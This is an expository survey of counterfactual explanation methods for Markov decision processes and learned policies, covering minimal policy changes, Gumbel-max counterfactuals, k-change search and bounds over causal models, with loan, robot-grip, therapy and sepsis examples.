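The variable iₛ indicates whether the policy changes in state s. Any change there, however small, makes Δₛ positive and forces iₛ to 1. If nothing changes, the solver sets iₛ to 0, because a higher value would increase the distance. Similarly, the constraints only require D∞ to be at least as large as every Δₛ, and minimisation reduces it to the largest of them.

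The equation for xₛ is the reachability equation from the introduction, except that the action probabilities are now unknown too, so it contains products of two unknowns. For the loan, the equation at Start is

x(Start) = p(apply) · (0.95 · x(Application) + 0.05 · x(Error)) + p(consult) · x(Consultation).

A new policy may also create states from which the client can no longer fail, such as those in a loop that the client never leaves. The equations then have more than one solution, but the true probabilities are always the smallest one, so they satisfy the limit if any solution does.

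The products make the program quadratic and nonconvex. A convex problem is much easier to search because the average of two acceptable solutions is also acceptable. Here, the average of two acceptable policies can exceed the limit on the probability of failure, which is 0.2 in this example. Of two clients who never quit at Rework, one applies straight away but would quit after a consultation, which gives a probability of rejection of 0.145. The other consults an adviser first and always applies afterwards, which gives 0.02. A client halfway between them consults first with probability 0.5, quits after a consultation with probability 0.5, and fails with probability 0.325.

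Kobialka and colleagues prove nonconvexity from the equation at Start. They write its right-hand side as a quadratic form and show that the matrix of second derivatives has negative eigenvalues, which a convex function cannot have.

The products arise only because policies may randomise. If every pₛₐ had to be 0 or 1, one could rewrite the program with linear constraints, as in the search for the smallest critical subsystem. But the impatient client's policy randomises at Error and Rework, so every answer would then differ from it at both states, even if a change at Error served no purpose.

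### How hard is the problem?

The nonconvexity theorem of Kobialka and colleagues does not rule out polynomial-time algorithms, although they state that it does. A closely related nonconvex problem, finding the policy with the lowest probability of failure, involves the same products of unknowns but can be reformulated as a linear program and solved in polynomial time. To show that counterfactual strategies are hard to compute, one would have to reduce a known hard problem to the problem of computing them. The paper lists the problem's complexity as a topic for future work, and the question still appears to be open.

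The closest result is for games without chance. In *Strategy Repair in Reachability Games*, Gaillard, Patrizi and Perelli (2023) study a player who tries to reach a target while an opponent tries to prevent it. Given a losing strategy, they look for a winning one that minimises d₀, the number of states where the two differ. They prove that deciding whether k changes are enough is NP-complete.

The proof starts from vertex cover, the problem of choosing at most k nodes of a network so that every link has a chosen node on at least one end. Each node v becomes a pair of states. In one, the player can go straight to the target or pass the turn to the opponent, and the original strategy always passes. In the other, the opponent can move the game to any neighbour of v. If two neighbouring nodes both keep the original decision, the opponent can send the game back and forth between them forever.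 The player therefore has to change the decision on at least one end of every link, and the fewest changes correspond to the smallest vertex cover.

This proof does not carry over directly to MDPs. If chance rather than an opponent picked the neighbour, a run through a connected network would eventually reach any node whose decision had changed, so one change would be enough to reach the target with probability 1, however many nodes a vertex cover needs. A limit on the probability of failure might still make the problem hard, but this would need a separate proof. Peng proves a hardness result for MDPs, but it concerns how strongly the return can curve as the policy changes, a quantity used to bound the loss from rounding.

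A step-by-step search can miss good combinations of changes, as *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) explains. If a policy is not optimal from every state, there is always a state where changing the action improves the result from that state without making it worse from any other. But improving the result from the initial state may require changes in two states at once. In the loan example, if the impatient client consults first but still quits after the consultation, the probability of rejection rises from 0.411 to 1. If the client applies after a consultation but still starts without one, it falls only to 0.402. Making both changes lowers it to 0.076. A search that keeps only changes that help substantially on their own would miss this combination.

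For games, Gaillard and colleagues give an exact, exponential-time algorithm that tries both changing and keeping the decision at each candidate state. They also give a fast greedy algorithm that always makes the change that rescues the most other states. With an additional rule for choosing states, it came close to the optimum in their experiments. Calamoneri, Gaillard and colleagues, in *Strategy Repair in Reachability Games via a Graph Quotientation*, speed up both algorithms by merging states that the search can treat as equivalent. They want few changes in order to save money when modifying a deployed strategy, not to explain failures. *Counterfactual Causality for Reachability and Safety based on Distance Functions* (2023) also looks for the closest winning strategies in such games, and uses them to define causes.

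### Experiments on banks and music sessions

Kobialka and colleagues tested their method on models that a learning algorithm had built from records of real processes. One dataset came from a service that tests programming skills, two from a bank's loan procedure and one from Spotify listening sessions. In the Spotify models, a session counts as a failure if it has fewer than 15 songs. For each model, they generated ten starting policies at random and tried eleven limits, from 0.0001 to 1. A commercial solver had 30 minutes and one processor core for each problem.

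The three smaller models caused no trouble:

| Model | States | Average time | Longest time | Solved optimally | No policy meets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming test | 64 | 0.01 s | 0.05 s | 90 | 20 |
| Bank, 2012 | 129 | 0.79 s | 4.24 s | 110 | 0 |
| Bank, 2017 | 158 | 1.00 s | 5.01 s | 100 | 10 |

The Spotify models are much larger, with up to about 15,000 states. The researchers built ten models for each tenth of the data from 10% to 100%, which gives 1,100 problems per size. For every size the solver found an optimal answer to at least 700 of these, usually within a few seconds. Those 700 are the problems with limits of 0.4 and above, which the paper describes as trivial. The starting policy already meets those limits, so no change is needed. With limits of 0.0001 and 0.1, the solver either found that no policy meets the limit or ran out of time before finding anything.

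The cases that needed an actual explanation lie in between, at limits of 0.2 and 0.3. This table shows what happened to the 200 problems of each size in that range:

| Share of sessions used | Average number of states | Optimal | Solved, perhaps not optimally | No policy meets the limit | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,703 | 10 | 0 | 188 | 2 |
| 20% | 7,972 | 7 | 9 | 143 | 41 |
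| 30% | 9,379 | 3 | 17 | 120 | 60 |
| 40% | 10,603 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 194 |
| 50% to 100% | 11,581 to 14,860 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 each |

The paper concludes that the method efficiently handles complex MDPs with up to 10,000 states and 20,000 transitions, but the table supports a weaker conclusion. Among 11,000 Spotify problems, the solver found 20 nontrivial answers that it could prove optimal and 26 more that may not be optimal. The average time in the middle range was about four and a half minutes for the smallest models and more than 22 minutes for models built from 30% of the data. The method is clearly fast enough for the bank models, which are closer in size to the processes that companies usually analyse.

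Much of the wasted time looks avoidable, because an ordinary model checker can compute the lowest probability of failure that any policy achieves. If this is above the limit, no change to the policy can meet it. Running this check first would leave the solver with only the problems where a minimal change exists. For those, Kobialka and colleagues suggest replacing the quadratic constraints with linear approximations, which should be faster but may return a policy that is only locally optimal.

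The program turns each answer into text. For one policy in the 2012 bank model, it reports that the client can lower the probability of a negative outcome from 0.64 to 0.09. After a cancelled application, the client should raise the probability of a follow-up call about the offer to 0.89. After that call, the client should send the offer back with probability 0.81 and never cancel. The general advice is to continue after the first offer instead of cancelling. Some details are less convincing, since a follow-up call about an offer sounds like something the bank does, not the client. The method can't guarantee that a client is able to follow the advice unless the model correctly separates the client's actions from the bank's.

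### Several answers instead of one

Wachter and colleagues recommended offering several alternatives for classifiers, and Kobialka and colleagues extend their method to find further answers that differ from those already found. To measure how diverse a set of policies is, they build a matrix with the entries

Kᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + total change between policies i and j)

and take its determinant. For two policies this is 1 − K₁₂². It is 0 if the policies are identical, 0.75 if their total difference is 1, and it approaches 1 as they move further apart. The program then minimises the distance to the original policy minus twice the determinant.

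With these weights, a second answer can still resemble the first. In the loan example, suppose that the first answer is to quit at Rework with probability 0.145, and use the average over the four decision states for d₁. Three candidates for the second answer then compare as follows:

| Second answer | Distance to the original | Determinant | Distance minus twice the determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
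| The first answer again | 1.69 | 0 | 1.69 |
| Never quit at Rework | 1.88 | 0.24 | 1.40 |
| Consult first, then apply with probability 0.87 | 3.47 | 0.91 | 1.64 |

The program ranks a stricter version of the same advice above the visit to an adviser, although most people would regard the visit as the real alternative. The second answer does not help a client who cannot face the rework. Giving diversity a larger weight would reverse the ranking.

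Kobialka and colleagues generated three answers per problem for the bank and programming-test models. All three were about the same distance from the original policy, and each changed some actions that the earlier answers had not. They measured how much was new in each answer by counting state-action pairs, so the results do not show whether a person would see the answers as different options.

### Changing a learned policy until it reaches a target

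All of this assumes a known model with a list of states. A policy trained by reinforcement learning is usually a neural network that controls a system too large or complicated for such a list. COUNTERPOL, the method of Deshmukh and colleagues, does not need a list of states or known transition probabilities. It only requires running the policy and observing the rewards.

The user chooses a target R for the return, which is the total reward of an episode. The target can be better or worse than the current performance. The method then looks for a policy π that minimises

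|J(π) − R| + k · KL(π₀ ‖ π)

where J(π) is the average return of π, π₀ is the original policy and k determines how much closeness matters. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how much two probability distributions differ. In a state s it is

Σₐ π₀(a|s) · log(π₀(a|s) / π(a|s)).

The divergence penalises some changes much more heavily than total variation does. If the impatient client stopped quitting at Rework, the total variation distance would be 0.7, but the divergence would be infinite, because the new policy would give probability 0 to an action the old one often took. COUNTERPOL averages the divergence over the states that the policy visits during sampled episodes, so, unlike d₁, its measure gives more weight to states visited often.

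The algorithm repeats the following steps:

1. Run the current policy for a few episodes and estimate its average return. Stop if the return is close enough to the target.
2. Estimate how a small change to the network's parameters would affect the return and the divergence.
3. Adjust the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the objective.
4. After a fixed number of adjustments (five or ten in the experiments), replace the reference policy π₀ with the current policy.

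Deshmukh and colleagues added the last step because the penalty otherwise kept the policy too close to the original to reach the target. But the step also removes the guarantee that the change is minimal. Each stretch of the search stays near the policy it started from, but nothing limits the total distance from the original, so another policy with the same return might be much closer.

Deshmukh and colleagues prove that when the target is the highest possible return, their procedure is equivalent to trust-region methods, a standard family of training algorithms that improve a policy in small steps. They present this as a new way to understand such training. The equivalence also means that training a policy until it achieves that return would count as finding a counterfactual explanation of it, which stretches the idea of a "smallest change".

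COUNTERPOL reaches its targets in CartPole, where a cart has to balance a pole for up to 500 steps. The researchers started from three policies with average returns of 236, 368 and 500 and set targets of 50, 250 and 450. All nine combinations ended within about 7 points of the target. Closer targets did not always need fewer updates, although the researchers say they do. From 368, reaching 250 took 1,340 updates on average, while reaching 50 took 108.

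The explanations come from comparing recordings of the old and new policies. In Lunar Lander, the old policy has an average return of 50. It starts slowly, drops quickly after half the distance and lands near the right-hand flag. With a target return of 100, the new policy descends evenly and lands further left, between the flags. With a target of 150, it also slows down before landing. With a target of 0, it falls freely and lands outside the flags. In another task, a two-legged robot that half kneels as it walks becomes upright and faster with a higher target, and kneels more with a lower one.

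An engineer could learn from such pairs which behaviours lowered the lander's score. But changing a network's parameters usually affects its behaviour in many states at once, so there is no short list of changed decisions like the one for the loan. Someone has to watch the runs and describe the difference, and different observers might notice different things. Deshmukh and colleagues report returns and numbers of updates, but they judge similarity to the original policy by eye.

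### Clients who follow the advice and banks that react

Neither paper tested its explanations on users. Kobialka and colleagues cite research in which people understood classifiers' decisions better when they saw several counterfactuals, but advice to change a policy is harder to use than advice to change an income. Since a randomised policy describes a type of client, a figure such as 0.145 makes more sense to the bank than to an individual client. The bank could treat it as a target, which would require about four out of five clients who now give up at Rework to continue. The experiments also started from random policies, so the results are of little use for predicting the changes that real clients would need. The researchers suggest running user studies and checking whether the recommended behaviour resembles anything in the recorded data.

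The method also assumes that the bank keeps behaving the same way when its clients change their behaviour. At present about 14% of impatient clients resubmit an application. Under the new policy about 41% would, so the bank would have to review almost three times as many resubmissions from them. It might become stricter in response. If it rejected 25% of resubmissions instead of 20%, the new policy would fail with probability 0.22 and violate the limit again.

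Even a tiny reaction from the bank would be enough to break the limit, because a policy that changes no more than necessary usually sits right at the limit. Setting a stricter limit than the one that matters leaves a margin, but requires a larger change. Kobialka and colleagues propose to model the bank as a second player in a stochastic game, where two players choose actions and chance also affects the outcome. Such a model would combine the opponent in the work on strategy repair with the probabilities of an MDP, and they expect it to require new theory.

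## The smallest change to the actions of one observed run

A bank that wants to lose fewer impatient clients needs to know how their policy should change. A single client who applied without help, was asked for rework and gave up needs to know only which of these decisions, had it been different, would have led to the loan. As the introduction explained, answering this means keeping the luck of that one occasion the same.

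*Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* turns this into an optimisation problem. Given an observed run and a number k, the task is to find the actions that would have given the best expected result under the same luck, while differing from the observed actions in at most k steps. The paper defines "the same luck" at every step using the Gumbel-max model, which Oberst and Sontag (2019) introduced in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* to review medical treatment policies learned by a computer.

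### Keeping the luck of a single step

In a Gumbel-max model, each possible next state s′ gets a score, and the system moves to the state with the highest one:

score(s′) = log δ(s, a, s′) + g(s′)

The first term comes from the MDP. The second is random noise, drawn separately for each state as g = −log(−log u), with u uniform between 0 and 1. This noise has a Gumbel distribution, which ensures that each state is chosen with exactly the probability δ(s, a, s′) that the MDP gives it. A state with probability 0 has a score of minus infinity and is never chosen.

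The noise terms represent the chance involved in the step. To find what another action would have led to, one keeps the noise terms, replaces the transition probabilities with those of the other action, and computes which next state is now selected.

Suppose a robot can pick up a part with grip A, which succeeds with probability 0.3, or grip B, which succeeds with probability 0.6. It used grip A and dropped the part. Only the difference D between the noise for failure and the noise for success matters. Grip A succeeds if D is below log(0.3/0.7), or about −0.85, and grip B succeeds if D is below log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. This leaves three cases:

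| Value of D | Grip A | Grip B | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below −0.85 | Succeeds | Succeeds | 0.3 |
| Between −0.85 and 0.41 | Fails | Succeeds | 0.3 |
| Above 0.41 | Fails | Fails | 0.4 |

The dropped part rules out the first row. The other two have a total probability of 0.7, and grip B succeeds in 0.3 of that, so the counterfactual probability of success is

(0.6 − 0.3) / 0.7 ≈ 0.43.

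Grip B still has a 0.6 probability of succeeding on the next part. The probability is lower for the dropped part because the failure is evidence that this part was hard to hold. If grip A had succeeded, grip B would certainly have succeeded too.

When there are many possible next states, a computer estimates these probabilities by sampling. The simplest method is to draw all the noise terms at random and discard every draw that would not have produced the observed next state. In the example, this keeps about 70% of the draws. If the observed step was rare, this method discards nearly all of them, so Oberst and Sontag also describe a faster one, which draws the winning score first and then draws the other scores from distributions cut off at that value. With either method, adding the sampled noise to the log-probabilities of the other action gives one possible counterfactual result, and repeating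 this many times gives the estimates.

### Stability, and what it leaves open

Oberst and Sontag chose this model because it satisfies a condition they call counterfactual stability. Suppose the result was i, and that p and p′ are the probabilities of the results under the action taken and under the alternative. If

p′ᵢ / pᵢ ≥ p′ⱼ / pⱼ,

the result would not have been j under the alternative. In other words, the result changes from i to j only if the alternative makes j more likely relative to i.

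Other causal models can violate this condition, as an example from their paper shows:

| Result | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the action taken | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Probability under the alternative | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

One could produce these results by laying the four probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and drawing a random point. If the result was 2, the point lay between 0.25 and 0.5. Under the alternative, that interval belongs to result 3. This model therefore implies that the alternative would have led to result 3, even though the alternative makes 3 less likely and leaves the probability of 2 unchanged. If results 3 and 4 swap places on the line, the model implies result 4 instead. As with the loan models in the introduction, no data could distinguish the two versions.

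When an action has only two possible results, stability is enough to determine the answer. Oberst and Sontag prove that stability then implies monotonicity, an older condition under which switching to an action with a higher probability of success never turns a success into a failure. The figure of 0.43 for the robot follows from monotonicity alone.

With more results, stability excludes some answers but does not select one. Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms*, derive a formula for the probability that a Gumbel-max model gives result i under both actions:

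1 / (1 + Σ max(pⱼ/pᵢ, p′ⱼ/p′ᵢ)), with the sum taken over all j other than i.

For result 2 in the table, this is 1/5.2, or about 0.19. Dividing by the 0.25 probability of observing result 2 gives 0.77, so the model keeps result 2 in 77% of cases and changes it to 4 in the rest. Another causal model could keep result 2 every time and still match both rows of the table without violating stability. Lorberbom and colleagues prove that when there are three or more results, no single model can preserve the result as often as possible for every pair of actions. They suggest choosing the model that does best on a stated criterion, such as giving the least variable estimates of how much an action helps. That may be useful for estimation, but it gives no reason to think the chosen model describes how this reviewer or this part behaves. The next section covers another option, which is to compute bounds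 that hold for all causal models.

### Changing at most k actions

Applying the one-step method to each step t of the observed run gives a table of counterfactual probabilities δₜ(s, a, s′). Each table covers all states and actions, because the alternative run may be in a different state at step t. Together the tables form a counterfactual MDP that starts in the same state as the observed run. Its probabilities change from step to step because each observed step gives information about the randomness at that step.

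To limit the number of changes, *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* adds a counter to the state. Let Vₜ(s, c) be the highest expected total reward from step t onwards if the alternative run is in state s and may still change c actions. With aₜ as the observed action and R as the reward, Vₜ(s, c) is the larger of two values:

- for keeping the action, R(s, aₜ) + Σ δₜ(s, aₜ, s′) · Vₜ₊₁(s′, c);
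- for changing it, the highest value of R(s, a) + Σ δₜ(s, a, s′) · Vₜ₊₁(s′, c − 1) over all other actions a.

Both sums run over all next states s′. When c is 0, only the first option remains. The value after the last step is 0, so the program can use dynamic programming to work backwards from the end of the run. The paper proves that the result is optimal.

Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for each part it picks up, and that it used grip A on three parts, picking up the first and dropping the other two. Switching to grip B for the first part gains nothing, since the robot already succeeded there. Switching for either of the others raises the expected total by 0.43. The best expected totals are therefore 1 with no changes, 1.43 with one and 1.86 with two, and a third change adds nothing. Without the record of what happened, switching to grip B would appear to gain 0.3 for each of the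 three parts.

The running time is proportional to n²mTk for n states, m actions, T steps and k changes. For a model with 5 states, 11 actions, 20 steps and three changes, that is about 16,500 elementary operations, which a computer does almost instantly. Estimating the counterfactual probabilities takes longer, about a minute per run in the paper's synthetic tests.

The answer is a policy rather than a fixed list of actions, because the luck can be only partly inferred from the observed run. The alternative run could therefore unfold in several ways, and the best remaining changes depend on which one occurs. To show someone an explanation, one samples runs from this policy, and different samples may contain different changes.

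Like Peng's method, the program finds the best result for a given number of changes. Because it covers every number of changes up to k, it also finds the fewest changes that reach a given result, which is how Lally and colleagues use it. In one of their examples, a robot on a grid ran into a fire. Changing one action so that the robot turns back towards the start avoids the fire in most alternative runs, but none of them reach the goal. With two changes, including a different move at the point where it entered the fire, more than 60% reach the goal. The smallest change therefore depends on whether the user asks how to avoid the fire or how to reach the goal.

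### Synthetic runs and therapy sessions

The researchers first tested the program on random MDPs with 20 states, 10 actions and 20 steps. The observed runs came from an optimal policy, except that 5% of the time it took a different action at random. The expected result improved in every case, and more changes brought larger improvements. This is unsurprising, because the program can always repeat the observed actions and so never does worse on average. In less predictable models, changing actions in hindsight brought larger relative gains, but the number of different explanations also grew quickly with k. The researchers therefore recommend small values of k when people have to read the output.

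They then used records from a clinical trial of cognitive behavioural therapy for depression. Each of the 73 patients attended between 10 and 20 weekly sessions. The states are five levels of severity, and the actions are 11 themes that a therapist could choose for a session. Changing up to three themes improved the expected result by more than 3% for only a fifth of the patients. The researchers conclude that most therapists chose almost optimally.

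The data give limited support for that conclusion. The records contain fewer than 1,400 transitions between sessions, spread over 55 combinations of severity and theme. The program also could not recommend a theme at a severity level where no therapist in the trial had used it. If the choice of theme hardly affects severity in the estimated model, changing themes will bring little improvement whether or not the therapists chose well.

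One patient's result improved by 9.5% on average. The recommended changes fell mainly on three sessions, the first when the patient began to get worse after a partial recovery. There the program often replaced work on thought patterns with behavioural activation, which encourages patients to take up pleasant activities again. A clinical psychologist from the trial considered this sensible, because severely depressed patients find it very hard to work on their thought patterns. This is encouraging, but it is one expert's opinion of one case, and the therapists who had treated the patients did not assess the explanations.

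Looking at single runs can also reveal mistakes in the model. Oberst and Sontag simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, removed the glucose readings and diabetes information from their records, and computed a new treatment policy from the remaining data. Standard estimates ranked the new policy above the original one, although it was much worse. The average over counterfactual runs was just as optimistic. They then looked at the patients, about 10% of the total, who had died but who, according to the model, would probably have lived under the new policy. In one such case, the new policy stopped treatment and the model predicted a quick discharge, while the full record showed dangerously low glucose.

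The counterfactual calculation did not detect this error, because it used the same faulty model. But it narrowed the search to cases where someone with the full medical record could see what was wrong.

### Continuous states and doses

Many quantities, such as blood pressure, vary continuously, and grouping them into a few levels loses information. *Finding Counterfactually Optimal Action Sequences in Continuous State Spaces* (Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2023) keeps the exact values and uses a model in which the noise can be calculated from the observed step. Suppose the model predicts that a patient's severity score will fall to 8 after a treatment, and it actually falls to 9. If noise is added to the prediction, it must have been +1. If the model predicts a score of 6 under another treatment, adding the same noise gives a counterfactual score of 7. Because no randomness remains, a fixed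 list of actions leads to exactly one alternative run.

This makes each replay simpler but the search harder. In a small discrete model, many action sequences lead to the same state, so the program solves the rest of the problem once for all those sequences. With continuous values, nearly every sequence leads to a different state. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez prove that finding the best k changes is NP-hard in this case.

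The method uses A* search, which first extends the partial sequence with the highest sum of the reward so far and an upper limit on the reward from the remaining steps. The limit relies on the assumption that patients in similar states who get the same treatment and have the same luck will develop similarly. If the best future reward from one state has a known upper limit, the best future reward from a nearby state cannot be much higher than that limit. The search is guaranteed to find the best sequence, although in the worst case it has to examine all of them. A typical problem with 12 steps, 25 possible treatments and three changes has over 3 million sequences, and the search did about as much work as checking 7,355 of them.

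The researchers applied the method to 15,992 real intensive-care patients with sepsis. With three treatments changed, the median improvement in a cumulative organ-failure score was 5%. For 176 patients, about 1%, the improvement was at least 15%, and the researchers suggest that doctors review these cases. In their example, the patient would have received more fluids early on, and later drugs that raise blood pressure in place of some of the fluids.

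The counterfactual answers are unique here only because the method assumes that each measurement has its own noise term and that a higher value of that term always moves the measurement in the same direction. Two models of this kind with the same transition probabilities give the same answer to every counterfactual question. As with the Gumbel-max model, the data cannot confirm this assumption. The method also assumes that no unrecorded factor influenced both the doctors' choices and the patients' recovery, which is doubtful in intensive care.

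When the actions are continuous too, as with insulin doses, the size of each change matters more than the number of changes. Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, instead add up the relative changes:

D = Σ |aₜ − a′ₜ| / (|aₜ| + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The method trains a policy to achieve a high reward while keeping D small, and can require the policy to follow a doctor's instructions in certain states. In one example, a simulated diabetes patient's insulin doses over one hour earned a reward of 12.8 for blood sugar control. An alternative set of doses with D = 1.13 earned 13.7 and followed the instruction to give 0.03 units whenever blood sugar was below 100 mg/dL.

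This method uses no causal model, so each alternative run starts from the same state as the observed run but draws new random events. One measure counts a success if at least one of several generated runs earns more reward than the observed one. After an unlucky run, repeating the original policy could meet that criterion. The results therefore indicate which doses tend to work better from that starting state, but do not establish what would have helped in the observed run.

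### When the observed run stops informing the alternative

Methods that keep the luck can also fail to use information from the observed run when the alternative moves an event to a different step. Suppose the client from the start of this section had seen an adviser first. In the observed run, the bank reviewed the application at the second step and the client quit at the third. In the alternative, the client is still with the adviser at the second step, and the bank reviews the assisted application at the third. The client's quitting at the observed third step gives no information about how strict the reviewer was, so the program gives the assisted application a 0.9 probability of immediate success, the same as for any other client. If both reviews had happened at the same step, the Gumbel-max answer would have been 0.8, as with the strict reviewer in the introduction.

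Kazemi, Lally and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes*, show when this happens in general. An observed step gives information only about the noise of states it could have led to. If the alternative step cannot lead to any of those states, its counterfactual probabilities are the MDP's ordinary probabilities. They also point out that repeating the observed action in a different state may make little sense. For example, the client cannot "quit" while the bank is reviewing the application, yet the program compares actions step by step.

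If the observation contains no relevant information, the ordinary probabilities are the correct answer under the model. But from that point on the explanation is general advice, and a reader may mistake it for a finding about this particular run. Part of the problem comes from assuming that luck is independent from one step to the next, when a strict reviewer, for example, would probably still be strict a day later.

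Kazemi and colleagues say that the observed run influences a step of an alternative run if that step and the corresponding observed step have at least one possible next state in common. Requiring this at every step would leave hardly any alternatives, so they require only that, from each step, some continuation meets the condition within a fixed number of steps, w. A larger w lets the alternative differ more from the observed run. They waive this requirement when fewer than w steps remain.

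To find the best run that meets this condition, their algorithm

1. collects all states to which the observed steps could have led;
2. searches backwards through the model for states that can reach one of these within w steps;
3. removes the other states, except near the end of the run, as well as any action that might lead to a removed state;
4. runs the k-change program on what is left.

This takes polynomial time and can make the counterfactual MDP much smaller. The table shows how many states remain, counting a state separately for each time step:

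| Model | w = 1 | w = 3 | w = 6 | w = 7 | No condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on a grid | 12 | 15 | 15 | 147 | 192 |
| Epidemic | 8 | 43 | 157 | 210 | 19,355 |
| Sepsis, patient dies | 11 | 14 | 3,477 | 4,055 | 6,996 |

Allowing only permitted runs can lower the reward. On the grid, the observed robot entered a dangerous square and stayed there. With w up to 6, no alternative was better, because every permitted run led back to that square. From w = 7, the robot could reach the goal with the highest possible value. For a sepsis patient who died, the result also did not improve much until w was large. For a patient who was still in treatment at the end, the best result was already possible with w = 3.

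Kazemi and colleagues conclude that a policy can be nearly optimal while the observed run still influences it. The last sepsis patient's run supports this, but the failed runs are less convincing. Once a run is stuck in a failure state, an alternative shares a possible next state with it only if the alternative could enter the same failure state. Requiring a shared next state therefore disfavours the alternatives that escape the failure most reliably.

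The condition also causes a problem in the epidemic model, which starts with one infected person, nine others who can catch the disease and 20 doses of vaccine. In the observed run, nobody uses a dose. The number of doses left is part of the state, so after a single vaccination the alternative can never again share a possible next state with the observed run. The method can therefore recommend vaccination only near the end, where the condition no longer applies, and a larger w helps by allowing earlier vaccination. Without the condition, vaccinating the infected person at the first step is the only change needed to stop the epidemic. A health officer would most want to see this explanation, so it would be better to report it and mark the steps after which its probabilities no longer depend on the observed run.

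## When the causal model and the probabilities are uncertain

The figure of 0.43 for the dropped part, like every recommendation of the k-change program, depended on an assumption that is not part of the MDP, usually the Gumbel-max model. The probabilities are often uncertain too, because they are estimated from a limited number of runs. Either kind of uncertainty can affect which actions had to be different. Recent methods therefore compute a range of counterfactual probabilities and look for changes that would have been enough anywhere in that range.

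### How far the answer can move

The robot picks up a part with probability 0.3 using grip A and 0.6 using grip B, and it has just dropped a part with grip A. Any causal model divides parts into four kinds, according to which grips would hold them on that occasion. If x is the share that both grips would hold, the two probabilities determine the other shares:

| Grip A | Grip B | Share of parts |
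|---|---|---|
| Holds | Holds | x |
| Holds | Drops | 0.3 − x |
| Drops | Holds | 0.6 − x |
| Drops | Drops | 0.1 + x |

No share can be negative, so x lies between 0 and 0.3. Grip A drops 0.7 of all parts, and grip B would hold 0.6 − x of them. The counterfactual probability that grip B would have held the dropped part is therefore

(0.6 − x) / 0.7,

which is 0.43 if x is 0.3 and 0.86 if x is 0. Every value in between fits the MDP equally well.

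Haugh and Singal (2024), in *A Counterfactual Analysis of the Dishonest Casino*, use three benchmark models to illustrate such ranges. In the first, a single noise term pushes both actions in the same direction, so grip B holds everything that grip A can hold, and the answer is 0.43. In the second, the actions have independent noise, and the answer is 0.60. In the third, a single noise term pushes the actions in opposite directions, and the answer is 0.86. The three loan models in the introduction, with answers of 0.8, 0.9 and 1, follow the same pattern.

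An engineer could learn about x by trying both grips on the same parts, but only if a part slips because of something lasting, such as its shape. If a brief vibration caused the slip, trying the other grip afterwards does not show what it would have done during the first attempt.

With two possible results, the Gumbel-max model always gives the same answer as the first benchmark. With more than two, stability does not single out the Gumbel-max model, but *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) describes a condition that does. The process must add random noise to a fixed score for each option and pick the option with the highest total, as in a classic theory of human choice, and the resulting probabilities must have the standard softmax form. This plausibly describes a person choosing between products, but it is less clear why it would describe a part slipping out of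 a gripper.

### Bounds over all causal models

The table for the two grips extends to a whole MDP. Instead of two grips, each kind of luck now covers every action in every state, so it is a complete list of which next state would follow from each state-action pair. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, start from a linear program with one unknown θᵤ for the probability of each list u. To bound the counterfactual probability of going from s to s′ under action a, the program minimises and then maximises

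Σ θᵤ / δ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁),

where the sum covers the lists that produce both the observed step and the step in question. There are two constraints:

- for every state, action and next state, the lists that produce that transition have a total probability equal to the one in the MDP;
- the θᵤ are not negative and add up to 1.

A computer solves linear programs quickly, but this one has |S|^(|S|·|A|) unknowns. Even a four-by-four grid with four moves gives 16⁶⁴ unknowns, or about 10⁷⁷.

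Lally and colleagues prove that nobody has to solve the program, because each bound depends only on the observed state-action pair and the one in question. Any way of matching the results of these two pairs extends to a complete causal model, since one can add the other pairs one at a time without disturbing what is already settled. Let p be the MDP's probability of the observed transition and q its probability of the transition in question. Then the counterfactual probability is

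- at least (q − (1 − p)) / p, or 0 if this is negative;
- at most q / p, or 1 if this is larger.

For the dropped part, p is 0.7 and q is 0.6, which again gives bounds of 0.43 and 0.86. The bounds are tight, meaning that some causal model reaches each of them. Lally and colleagues show that these bounds agree with earlier ones that Li and Pearl derived in a different setting.

The formulas give a narrow range when the observed step was very likely. But if p is 0.1, the range is 0 to 1 for every q between 0.1 and 0.9. The bounds are therefore least informative after unlikely events, and the failures of a well-designed system are often unlikely.

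The range has to be so wide because a robot's slip could have different causes. Suppose the slip had a probability of 0.1, and a move from another square would normally succeed with probability 0.9. If the whole floor was wet, the other move would have failed too, but if the robot slipped on a loose tile, the other move would probably have succeeded. When the two moves have no possible next state in common, the Gumbel-max model gives the other move a 0.9 probability of success, because it attaches separate noise to each destination. This rules out the wet floor without any evidence against it.

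### Stability and monotonicity as assumptions

Wide ranges at single steps add up over a long run, so Lally and colleagues narrow them with two assumptions. One is stability, under which the result changes only to something that the alternative makes relatively more likely. The other is new, and they call it counterfactual monotonicity. (It differs from the older monotonicity condition for two results.) It has two parts:

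- The result that occurred is at least as likely under the alternative as the MDP says.
- A result that could have occurred but did not is at most as likely under the alternative as the MDP says.

For the dropped part, the assumption means that the failure of grip A cannot raise the probability of success with grip B above 0.6. This lowers the upper bound from 0.86 to 0.60 and leaves the lower bound at 0.43.

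In general, let r be the MDP's probability that the alternative leads to the observed result. If the observed action and the alternative have possible results in common, the bounds are:

| Result of the alternative | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| The observed one | r, or the remainder if larger | r / p, but at most 1 |
| Another one, excluded by stability | 0 | 0 |
| Another one that could have occurred in the observed step | The remainder, but at least 0 | q |
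| Another one that could not have occurred there | The remainder, but at least 0 | q / p, but at most 1 − r |

The remainder is 1 minus the sum of the upper bounds of all other results. If the two actions share no possible result, neither assumption has any effect and the simpler formulas above apply.

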